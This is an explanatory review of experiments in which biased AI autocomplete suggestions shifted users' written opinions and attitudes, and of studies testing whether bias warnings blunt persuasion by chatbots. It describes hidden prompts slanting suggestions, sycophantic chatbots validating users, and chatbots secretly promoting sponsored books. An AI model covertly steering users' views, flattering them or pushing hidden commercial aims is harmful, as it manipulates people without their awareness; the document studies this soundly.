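# Biased AI writing suggestions, users' attitudes and the failure of bias warnings

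## AI writing suggestions and the 2023 experiment

An AI writing assistant is a program that suggests text to people as they write. Most familiar are inline suggestions, which appear in grey at the cursor and continue what the writer has typed. The writer can accept, edit or ignore them. A language model generates the suggestions, and whoever operates the model can bias them toward one side of a disputed issue. Researchers at Cornell University and partner institutions have studied whether biased suggestions change what users believe as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) found that they changed both, on one topic and in one sitting. A later paper in *Science Advances* examined other societal issues, as Dolan reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important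 topics* (2026).

### How an inline suggestion can take a side

Ordinary office software already offers inline writing suggestions. Gmail shows them unless the user turns them off, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, and pressing Tab accepts one. Google's *Use Smart Compose and Smart Reply* describes the same feature in Docs, Slides and Sheets. The suggestions, shown in grey, come from a language model, a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given string of words. When the writer pauses, the editor sends the draft to the model and displays the continuation it returns.

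The software usually sends the draft to the model with instructions, known as a prompt, that the writer never sees. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), the hidden prompt set up GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as an autocomplete assistant, gave the topic of the text and limited each suggestion to ten words. That prompt is neutral, but an operator could make it partisan just by adding a line naming the position the suggestions should support, and the writer's screen would look the same.

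In commercial products, several parties write such instructions. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, describe a stack in which the model's developer writes one layer and the company that builds an application adds another, while the end user sees neither. A single instruction can affect the slant of a model's output. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, examined the "Explain this post" button on the social network X, which has the model Grok supply context for other people's posts. Using X's public prompt template and 78 posts about abortion, they found that Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. When they deleted one guideline, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the asymmetry was no longer statistically significant. Models can also slant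 text without being instructed to. The same researchers told nine models to improve or draft posts while preserving the meaning of the human original, and the models still shifted the opinions in the text, mostly in the same direction across models.

Jakesch and colleagues call the influence that may result "latent persuasion". Unlike ordinary persuasion, it doesn't require anyone to compose a message for an audience, who could then ask who wrote it and why. A model that produces some views more often than others makes those views easier to express, much as a pre-ticked box makes one choice easier than another. This slant may be an accident of how developers built the model, and it may differ between products or users. People also encounter the suggested views at an unusual moment, while writing a sentence of their own. Mor Naaman, a co-author of the 2023 study, says in *Writing with AI help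 can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

### Measuring a shift

Writing with a biased assistant, meaning one that experimenters have instructed to favour a side, could change a person's written opinion, their attitude, or both. The written opinion is the position the finished text expresses. The attitude is the person's own position, which these studies measure with survey questions after the writing. The two can differ. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI help, and readers judged the writers to be more opinionated when AI had helped. The writers objected to many of the distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text. A slanted paragraph is therefore weak evidence that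 the writer's attitude has changed, so an experiment on persuasion has to measure both.

An experiment also needs a control group, people who do the same task without the treatment being tested. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, a difference in the average answers afterwards is evidence that the treatment had an effect. Researchers often express that difference as an effect size, *d*, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. A *d* of 0.5 means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's rules of thumb label 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Glaser, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions*, note that these labels have no empirical basis. They cite benchmarks from published social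 psychology, where 0.15 is small, 0.36 medium and 0.65 large, and warn that published effects tend to be too high because null results often go unpublished.

Researchers preregister a study by recording its hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect the data. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues explain in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) that this limits researchers' freedom to adjust an analysis after seeing the results, though it cannot fix a poor plan. Jakesch and colleagues report no preregistration for the 2023 experiment, but they published their data and analysis code. The team preregistered the 2026 experiments.

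### The design

In the 2023 experiment, researchers asked 1,506 American adults, recruited through the online panel Prolific, whether social media is good for society. Participants saw a mock-up of a Reddit discussion page and had to reply in at least five sentences. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The 507 people in the control group wrote unaided, 508 wrote with an assistant whose suggestions favoured social media, and 491 wrote with an assistant whose suggestions opposed it. The task took about six minutes on average and paid $1.50.

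The researchers built the writing platform and used it again for the 2026 experiments. Its code is now public as *AI-CRP*. When a participant stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the editor requested a continuation, which appeared about 1.5 seconds after the pause began. It came up letter by letter, with small random delays, as if someone were typing. Each suggestion was at least two sentences long, which is long by the standard of an email program. Participants accepted suggestions word by word with the Tab key or a button, and could ask for a different one.

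The suggestions came from GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model family and long since superseded. To bias them, the researchers added two pieces of text that participants never saw. The first came before the draft. It repeated the discussion question and added "Explain why social media is good for society", or "bad" for the opposing group. In trials this worked until a writer argued firmly for the other side, after which the suggestions supported the writer's view. The researchers therefore placed a second instruction immediately before the last sentence of the draft, asking for one sentence that continued the essay by explaining why social media is good (or bad). This instruction moved as the draft grew, so it was always close to the point where the model began writing.

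Raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the assistants proposed supported the intended side, compared with 62% of the suggestions that continued a sentence the participant had already begun.

To measure written opinion, the researchers split the posts into 9,223 sentences and gave them to 500 separate judges. Each judge labelled 25 sentences as calling social media good for society, bad, both, or neither. When two judges labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. To measure attitude, the researchers surveyed participants after the writing task, asking whether, overall, they would say social media is good for society. They asked this after some other questions to make its link to the writing task less obvious.

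### What changed in the text and in the survey

Both measures moved toward the assistant's side.

| Group | Sentences calling social media good | Sentences calling it bad | Survey: good for society | Survey: not good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant in favour | 45% | 25% | 45% | 25% |
| Control group | 28% | 36% | 35% | 33% |
| Assistant against | 18% | 53% | 26% | 41% |

Jakesch and colleagues scored each sentence of the posts −1 for bad, 1 for good and 0 for anything else. Each assisted group differed from the control group by about 0.29. With a standard deviation of 0.58, that gives a *d* of 0.5, which they call large, though it is medium by Cohen's labels. The posts were slanted from the first sentence onward.

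The shift in attitude was less than half as big, with a *d* of 0.22 for the assistant in favour of social media and 0.19 for the one against it. As the table shows, ten more people in every hundred called social media good with the favourable assistant than in the control group, and eight fewer said that it was not. Scoring the survey answers the same way gives an average of 0.02 in the control group and 0.20 in the group with the favourable assistant. Dividing the difference of 0.18 by the standard deviation of roughly 0.82 gives 0.22. By social psychology benchmarks, this is an effect between small and medium, and it followed a single writing task of a few minutes.

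One of the headline figures needs care. Jakesch and colleagues write that people with the favourable assistant were "2.04 times more likely" than the control group to argue that social media is good. A reader would naturally take the control group's share of 28%, double it, and arrive at 57%. But they also state that their statistics come from logistic regression, and that method yields a ratio of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For a share of 28% they are 0.28 / 0.72, or 0.39. Multiply by 2.04 and the odds become 0.79. Converting back, 0.79 / (1 + 0.79) is 0.44, so the share should be about 44%, and the share in the table is 45%. The actual increase in the share is a factor of 1.6. For the assistant against social media the rise from 36% to 53% is likewise a doubling of the odds and a factor of 1.5 in the share. (The running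 text of the paper puts the control group's share at 38%, but the 36% in its chart fits the doubling better.)

Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, describe how odds ratios are misread as risk ratios in medical trials. The two ratios are nearly equal when an outcome is rare, below about 10%, and differ more as it becomes common. The stronger reading reached the public in Cornell's account of the study, where Waldron wrote that participants with an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. The finding that the text shifted still holds, but the shift is smaller than "twice as likely" suggests.

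### Acceptance and awareness

Participants with an assistant wrote most of their sentences (63%) without accepting any of its words. About a quarter of the sentences mixed their words with the model's, and 11.5% came entirely from the model. About one participant in four accepted nothing, while for one in ten, more than three quarters of the post came from the model. People accepted more from the assistant when its suggestions seemed to match their own view.

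Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Among those whose opinion it supported, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those whose opinion it contradicted, 30% disagreed and 52% found the suggestions balanced. Participants also tended not to notice the assistant's effect on them. Only 34% of those who shared its view and 20% of those who held the opposite view said that it had inspired or changed their argument.

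### Convenience and guesswork

Paid participants have a reason to finish quickly, so they may have accepted suggested sentences to save time, in which case their posts would reveal little about their opinions. Jakesch and colleagues addressed this concern by comparing writing times. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap from the control group was 0.38 among people who spent less than 160 seconds on the post and 0.20 (*d* = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes. Convenience therefore explained some of the gap but not all of it. The comparison is somewhat loose because participants set their own pace, and fast and slow writers may differ in other ways. The survey is better evidence of participants' opinions because they answered it later, with no suggestions on the screen to accept.

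Participants may also have guessed the purpose of the experiment and given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. When asked, most supposed that the study concerned views of social media or the use of writing assistants, but about 14% mentioned a possible effect of the assistant on opinions. That share is large enough to matter given the size of the effect, and Jakesch and colleagues do not report the results without these people. If 14% of the favourable group had answered "yes" only to please the researchers, the group's average would have risen by about 0.14, compared with an observed 0.18. This would explain most of the shift, but only if everyone who guessed the purpose complied. To comply, they also had to notice which way the assistant leaned, and most participants did not. The objection therefore looks weak, though this judgement relies on what people chose to admit about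 their suspicions.

### Limits of the 2023 experiment

Jakesch and colleagues chose a mild topic because they wanted an issue on which people had mixed views and would deliberate. They leave open whether the result would hold on topics where people's convictions are entrenched. Waldron mentions that the team repeated the experiment on another topic and again saw participants swayed, but gives no figures.

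The researchers also made the bias deliberately strong to learn what a slanted model could do, and they expect most products to lean less consistently. But they note that their participants used the assistant once, whereas people use real ones for months, so the experiment could understate the effect of a weaker slant. Both points are plausible, and the data are not enough to determine which matters more. It is also unknown how long the shift in attitudes lasted. The researchers thought it was "likely transient" but report no second measurement of attitude.

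The control group wrote without an assistant, so the experiment had no balanced assistant for comparison. This matters less than it might, because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions, an effect that AI help alone could not produce.

The most awkward gap is that the researchers asked participants about their prior views only at the end, because they feared that people who stated a position first would feel bound to it. This doesn't undermine the average effect, since random assignment should have made the groups alike at the start. But the researchers could not tell whether a given person changed sides, grew more certain or formed an opinion for the first time. The recollections were also biased, with participants remembering their earlier views as closer to the assistant's by 14% of a standard deviation. Every comparison between people whom the assistant "supported" and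 people whom it "contradicted", including the figures on who noticed the bias, depends on those recollections.

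## Two experiments on attitudes to societal issues

Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that companies deliberately building bias into AI tools has become "a very plausible scenario" since 2023. In March 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* with Naaman, Jakesch, Bhat and two other colleagues. They chose more divisive topics than social media and tried to address some of the gaps in the 2023 design. This section relies on the researchers' public statements and on press reports, which give the main results but few of the underlying statistics.

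### Experiment 1: suggestions against a list

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received inline suggestions of about 24 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics.

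Participants gave their position on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Those who had written with the biased assistant were almost half a point closer to its side than the control group, or about 12% of the scale's four-point range. In the 2023 survey, the comparable shift was 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 9% of the range, although that survey offered three answers rather than five.

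Converting the half-point shift to an effect size requires the standard deviation of the answers, which the press reports do not give. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation can be at most 2, which happens when half the people choose 1 and half choose 5. The shift is therefore a *d* of at least 0.25, and with a more ordinary standard deviation of 1.25 it would be 0.4. The effect was probably larger than the *d* of about 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found.

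Reading the same arguments in a list shifted people's attitudes less than seeing them as writing suggestions, so the quality of the arguments alone does not explain the whole shift. In Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*, Choi Kiyeong, a former professor of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University, picks this out as the interesting result. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a similar pattern for chatbots. A conversation with GPT-4o moved the political opinions of British adults 41% more than a static AI-generated message did, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more.

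However, the list differed from the suggestions in several ways. People read the list before writing, and may have skimmed it or forgotten much of it by the time they wrote. The suggestions appeared repeatedly at the cursor, and each continued what the writer had just typed. The comparison is good evidence that how arguments are presented to a writer matters, but it can't separate the effect of timing from the effects of repetition or fit with the draft.

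### Experiment 2: four topics and an earlier measurement

In Experiment 2, the researchers randomly assigned 1,097 people to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking (extracting oil and gas by injecting fluid into rock). GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The suggestions on the death penalty were liberal. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Some participants also received a warning or a debriefing about the bias, but neither reduced the shift in attitudes.

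The researchers had measured all participants' attitudes weeks before the writing task. Participants with the biased assistant shifted toward its side, while the control group did not shift. Scientific American reports a shift across all the topics. Dolan reports a shift of almost half a point for Experiment 1, but Science News gives that figure for the whole study, so the size of the shift on these four topics is less certain.

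Measuring attitudes in advance avoids the biased recollections of the 2023 experiment, but a question about the death penalty can change how people approach a later task on the same subject. According to Blackwell and colleagues, questions asked before a treatment may prime people, while answers collected after it may already reflect the treatment. A delay of several weeks is a reasonable compromise, though they note that some studies have found priming effects that last that long.

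The control group makes the earlier measurement much more useful. Without a control group, a change over several weeks could be due to the news or to thinking the issue through while writing an essay. People in the control group lived through the same weeks and also wrote essays, but their attitudes did not change.

Online samples can lean to one side; in the 2023 experiment, six out of ten participants described themselves as liberal. Here, the assistants favored liberal positions on some topics and conservative positions on others, and participants moved in both directions. The shift is therefore less likely to mean only that a liberal sample was ready to move further left, or that GPT-4 wrote better arguments for liberal positions. But each topic had an assistant on one side only, so the design cannot show whether people would have moved as easily the other way on the same issue. The 2023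 experiment was stronger on that point because it had two opposing assistants on one topic.

### What participants noticed

About three quarters of the people who received biased suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or argument. The team had seen the same pattern in 2023.

These answers are weaker evidence of unawareness than they first appear. "Reasonable and balanced" combines two judgements, so a person who noticed the slant may still agree with the statement because they found the suggestions reasonable. The denials of influence are also compatible with the average shift. On a scale of whole numbers, attitudes could move by an average of almost half a point if just under half of the users moved by one step and the rest did not move. In that case, most people who said that the assistant had not changed their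 mind would be right. Still, the results show that a group's average attitude can move while most of its members report no influence, which makes the effect hard to detect from users' own accounts.

### Did people who accepted nothing also shift?

About 30% of participants who had the assistant in Experiment 1 accepted none of its text. Dolan writes that their attitudes shifted too, and Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports the same of people who saw the suggestions but used none. If this is right, declining the suggestions offers little protection. Williams-Ceci is more cautious in her interview with Dolan, saying that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions" and that exposure "may be enough".

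Her sentence could describe an average over everyone who had the assistant, whether or not they accepted any suggestions. That average is the right main result for such an experiment, but it cannot show what happened to the people who accepted none. If their attitudes did not shift at all, the other 70% would have had to shift by 0.45 / 0.7, or 0.64 points, on average to produce the group's 0.45-point shift. That is entirely possible.

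Testing the stronger claim means comparing the participants who accepted none of the suggested text with the control group. This comparison is no longer randomized, because participants decided whether to accept text after seeing it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2019), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that selecting participants by something measured after the treatment can bias a result in any direction and by any amount. They found this practice in 46.7% of the experimental articles published in three political science journals between 2012 and 2014.

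In this case the bias probably makes a shift harder to detect. Participants in 2023 accepted more text when the assistant seemed to share their view, so the people who accepted nothing from an assistant in favour of testing were probably more sceptical of testing than average. If the control group averages 3.0 and these sceptics would have averaged 2.6 without the assistant, suggestions that move them by 0.4 bring them level with the control group, and the comparison shows no effect. Any shift that still appears would underestimate the real one.

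The opposite is also possible. Firm supporters of testing who have plenty to say may not need suggestions, and if many of them accepted none, they would look persuaded even though their views hadn't changed. Experiment 2 allows a better test because researchers can compare each person's answer with their earlier one, which removes differences in starting point. Even then, people whom the suggestions persuaded may have accepted more of them for that reason, which would leave the hardest to persuade among those who accepted none.

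Some people therefore probably shifted their attitudes without accepting any suggested text, but the size of their shift is uncertain. Even they may have used the suggestions, since a writer can read one and then type the same argument in other words.

### Neutral suggestions and a backlash

Neither the 2023 paper nor the reports on the two Cornell experiments describe a group that wrote with a neutral assistant. *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 672 people that included such a group. Participants read closely matched résumés from "Jennifer" and "John", two applicants for a financial analyst job, then evaluated each from memory in about 150 words. GPT-4o suggested short phrases as they wrote. The phrases about John were always neutral, while those about Jennifer were neutral for one group, stressed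 warmth for another ("warm and friendly") and competence for the third ("courageous and decisive"). Participants had to view suggestions at least eight times but could reject them all, and they accepted about three quarters.

| Suggestions about Jennifer | Participants who would enjoy working with her more than with John | Would hire her | Average salary for Jennifer | Average salary for John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
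| Neutral | 149 | 41.5% | $64,132 | $65,116 |
| Warmth | 158 | 39.7% | $64,174 | $64,845 |
| Competence | 126 | 44.6% | $64,446 | $64,802 |

The suggestions changed how participants saw Jennifer, sometimes to her disadvantage. In the group shown competence phrases, 98 people would have trusted her over John to lead a difficult project, compared with 75 in the warmth group, which was roughly the same size. The competence group's difference from the neutral group was not reliable. However, fewer people in the competence group expected to enjoy working with her than in either of the other groups, and they rated her as less warm and less friendly than the neutral group did. Liu and colleagues see signs of backlash, a social penalty for women who show traits stereotypically associated with men, but say that they cannot establish the cause from their data. A designer who biases an assistant for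 a good purpose can evidently also change judgements that they did not mean to change.

The salary result is weaker than the University of Chicago's summary suggests. The university, where the researchers work, says the competence phrases "eliminated the salary gap". The gap between John and Jennifer fell from $984 with neutral phrases to $356 and was no longer statistically significant. But Liu and colleagues tested the gap within each group separately, and finding a significant gap in one group but not in another does not show that the two gaps differ. The gap was also smaller with warmth phrases ($671) than with neutral ones, although warmth phrases should have reinforced the stereotype. Hiring choices did not change detectably.

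Because everyone in this experiment had AI help, the differences between groups must come from the content of the suggestions. This supports the Cornell team's interpretation of its own results, but participants rated the candidates with their written evaluations on the screen, so the ratings may partly reflect that text. The Cornell surveys are a better measure of attitude because they came after the writing and mixed in other topics. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent link between how many suggestions people accepted and their salary or hiring decisions. That would fit an effect of exposure alone, but it is weak support because the hiring decisions had barely changed.

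There was no unaided group here, but Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) included one in *Contaminated Collaboration*, along with neutral and biased AI groups. They asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional man or woman. Students with AI help consulted a chatbot instead of receiving inline suggestions. The share of sentences describing the person as independent or goal-driven was higher in essays about men than in essays about women, by 12 percentage points without AI, 3 points with the neutral model and 24 points with the biased one. The neutral model did not make the writing more stereotyped, and may have made it less so. The groups were small, with about 20 essays about each gender, and the study did not measure students' beliefs.

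### From a survey answer to an election

Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". He has a point that a small effect on many people could matter in a close state. However, the experiments measured positions on issues, not votes, and a person can move half a point on fracking and still support the same candidate.

The number of people who would have to use the biased assistant to change 20,000 votes depends on what share of them would change their vote. If one user in a hundred did, it would take two million users who had written about a relevant topic. At one in a thousand, it would take 20 million, more people than live in Pennsylvania. Neither experiment estimates that rate.

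Attitude shifts are also a poor guide to behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with a chatbot made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But across different models and types of conversation, the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. A half-point shift in a survey could therefore accompany a larger or smaller change in behaviour than one would expect. The hiring experiment is closer to voting, because participants had to choose between two candidates. Their impressions shifted, but their choices did not detectably change.

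An effect on an election would also have to last until people voted. Both Cornell experiments measured only short-term effects, and the evidence on duration comes from chatbots that argued with people openly:

- In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.
- In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect fell from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 when researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, which is about 14% of the original.
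- *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found a shift in moral judgements that was still present after two weeks, but with only about 50 participants and a result just inside the usual threshold for significance.

If the shift in attitudes from inline suggestions faded at the rates found in the two larger studies, a half-point shift would shrink to between 0.07 and 0.2 points. It might fade more slowly, because people may hold on to a view they believe they reached themselves. It might also fade faster, because a few suggested phrases give people less to remember than a long conversation does. Regular users would also see suggestions repeatedly, and Dolan notes that it is still unclear whether repeated exposure would compound the shift.

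## Experiments on warnings about biased AI

Most people who wrote with a biased assistant did not notice its slant, so the Cornell researchers expected pointing it out to weaken the effect. In Experiment 2 they tested forewarning (telling people before exposure that a source is biased or intends to persuade) and debriefing (telling them afterwards). Neither reduced the shift in attitudes. Six months later, other researchers reported that a warning of a few sentences had cut a chatbot's effect on political attitudes by about half.

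### Reasons to expect warnings to work

Psychologists have studied forewarning since the early 1960s. In a typical experiment, they tell some participants that a message against their own view is coming, give everyone the message and compare attitudes afterwards. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) cites an earlier review of 12 such studies, in which warnings reduced persuasion with an average correlation of 0.18. That corresponds to a *d* of about 0.37, at least as large as the attitude shift Jakesch and colleagues measured in 2023.

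Warnings seem to work mainly by making people argue back. Someone who expects a challenge thinks of reasons for their own view and looks for flaws in the message. People warned that someone intends to persuade them may also feel reactance, a wish to protect their freedom to disagree. Arguing back takes attention and a reason to care. In two experiments from 1992 that Wood and Quinn include, warnings reduced persuasion by a *d* of about 1.5, but the effect vanished when the researchers distracted people between the warning and the message, or when the topic had no consequences for them. The groups had only 10 to 40 people each, however, and in another study people resisted strongly despite a distraction and a delay.

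Research on misinformation also suggested that warnings could work. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that warnings and debriefings had given people "immunity" against believing false claims. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment in which researchers bought YouTube ads to show about 5.4 million users 90-second videos about manipulation techniques. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content. In some of the experiments on AI, however, people recognised manipulation but showed little resistance to it.

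### The warned and debriefed groups in Experiment 2

The Cornell researchers warned some participants before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Naaman told Scientific American that they asked people "to be careful, that the AI is going to be (or was) biased". Science News compares the warning to the standard disclaimer "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." These descriptions suggest different warnings, since a product can make mistakes without favouring a side.

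Williams-Ceci told Dolan that neither measure "made any dent" in the shift, and later said in the same interview that the information "didn't reliably reduce" it. The second wording is safer, because finding no significant reduction means that the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was small compared with the variation expected by chance. The true reduction may be zero or just too small for the experiment to detect.

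The warnings could have reduced the shift considerably without the reduction being statistically significant. Suppose the researchers had divided the 1,097 participants equally among four groups: no assistant, a biased assistant alone, the assistant with a warning, and the assistant with a debriefing. Each group would have about 274 people. If the answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 on the five-point scale, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 0.21 points. If the warned group shifted 0.1 points less than the unwarned group, the reduction would not be significant, but the true reduction could be as large as 0.31 points, or two thirds of a 0.45-point shift. The real margin was probably narrower because the researchers could compare people's answers with their earlier ones. Even so, the result is better evidence that the warnings failed to remove the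 effect than that they did nothing.

The failure of debriefing is less surprising, because people can correct for an influence only if they have some idea of how much it changed their view, and most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them.

### A warning that roughly halved attitude change

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political topic, discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to change their minds, and gave their opinion again. Before the conversation, some read a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. They also read that the models can "have motives beyond just providing accurate information", that people can prompt them to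 persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

Across both experiments, the warning cut attitude change by 48.1%, with a 95% interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. It did not significantly lower people's general trust in AI.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. The outcome combined survey answers with a decision about which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation, so it did not rest entirely on stated views. The second experiment provides weaker evidence on its own. Its 1,216 participants discussed one of 15 topics with Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points, but the 95% interval ran from a 6.5-point reduction to just past zero (*p* = 0.053; researchers usually require a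 value below 0.05). A longer version, which also revealed which side the AI would argue for, reduced attitude change by 3.5 points (*p* = 0.046), with no detectable difference between the two warnings.

Without a warning, attitudes moved an average of 8.4 points toward the chatbot's position. A 48.1% reduction would bring that down to about 4.4. This is only a rough illustration, because when Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, they got 2.1 points, which would leave a shift of 6.4. The two methods weight the topics differently, and the shift varied a lot from topic to topic. A fair reading is that warnings reduced the shift by two to four points.

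Persuasion accounts for only part of the 8.4 points. The chatbot argued against nearly everyone's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody argues with them. No warning can prevent that part of the change, so the cut in persuasion may have been larger than the percentage suggests.

### Warnings of political slant and of error

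*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) also found that warnings helped people resist a chatbot, though the effect was smaller. The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then argued for the economists' view over three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, one group saw no message, another read a general notice that AI systems can be biased, and two more read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the political party they opposed. The stronger version of this last warning added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

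On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a message, 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The partisan warnings cut persuasion by 23% and 28%, and both had a significantly larger effect than the general notice. People who read the stronger warning wrote more in the conversation and argued more, which is consistent with research on forewarning.

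Here, though, the chatbot had instructions to stay truthful, and the warnings helped people keep mistaken beliefs. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning. A warning that makes people doubt a source can make them less likely to accept its good arguments as well as its bad ones.

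In Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified images of fictional tissue samples by whether they contained more dark cells or more light cells. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 images, but it was always wrong about one type of sample, which appeared in 10 of them. The table shows the share of those 10 samples that participants misclassified while they had the AI's advice.

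| Experiment | Participants | What the warned group read | Errors, warned | Errors, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 20% of this AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 2 | 198 | AI systems can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% |
| 3 | 243 | Same text as in Experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

In Experiment 1, another group read the same information worded more favorably, that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and misclassified 20%. Experiment 3 added a group without AI advice, which misclassified only 4%. People who were warned therefore made about eight times as many errors as they would have made without the advice.

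Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that the warning in Experiment 3 reduced bias after the researchers switched the AI off. At that point the warned group misclassified 15% of these samples, the unwarned group 24% and the group that never had advice 6%. Only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the group without advice, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The salary gaps in the hiring experiment had the same problem.

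The same text and nearly the same task produced a 13-point reduction in one experiment and a 3-point reduction in the next. With about 80 people in each group, the margin of error in Experiment 3 was roughly 12 points, so the true reduction could have been as large as the earlier one. The Cornell result also comes from a single test of one set of warnings.

### Labels on sycophantic and commercial chatbots

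A sycophantic AI agrees with users and flatters them even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that treated their actions as justified. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout. The first group's banner identified the chatbot as AI, the second's added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. A control group saw no banner.

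Identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two labels about sycophancy slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals (*d* = 0.16 to 0.18) and how objective they thought it was (*d* = 0.11), but did not significantly reduce their belief that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to repair the conflict.

The paper's title overstates the contrast in the data. The two labels about sycophancy lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09, close to the significant drop of 0.11 in perceived objectivity. Ibrahim and colleagues had also preregistered that they would call a label ineffective only if the 95% interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. Only one of the four comparisons for these two labels met that criterion. The labels may have slightly reduced the chatbot's influence, but the experiment cannot show what fraction of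 that influence any reduction would represent, because every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot.

A shopping choice is a more concrete outcome than a survey answer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose one to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote those books.

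Another group used the same kind of chatbot after reading that it would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted product. Their average score for identifying promoted books was 35.1%, compared with 17.9% without the warning and labels. But 55.5% of them still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points lower than without the warning and labels. That drop was not significant, and the reported standard errors imply an interval from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1.

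Salvi and colleagues also tested a form of debriefing. They first let participants exchange their book for a dollar, then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points from roughly a third. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so the labels apparently had not made the chatbot's motive fully clear.

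### What could explain the conflict

People can object during a conversation, and those whom DiGiuseppe and Robison warned did argue. They cannot reply to an inline suggestion. This difference may matter, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because labels had little effect in conversations with the sycophantic and commercial chatbots.

Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned an intent to persuade, which might provoke reactance where a notice about errors would not. The other experiments fit this idea poorly. Salvi and colleagues told shoppers that the chatbot would promote products, and most still chose a sponsored one. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned only that the AI might "inadvertently" reflect the other party's views, and this milder warning worked.

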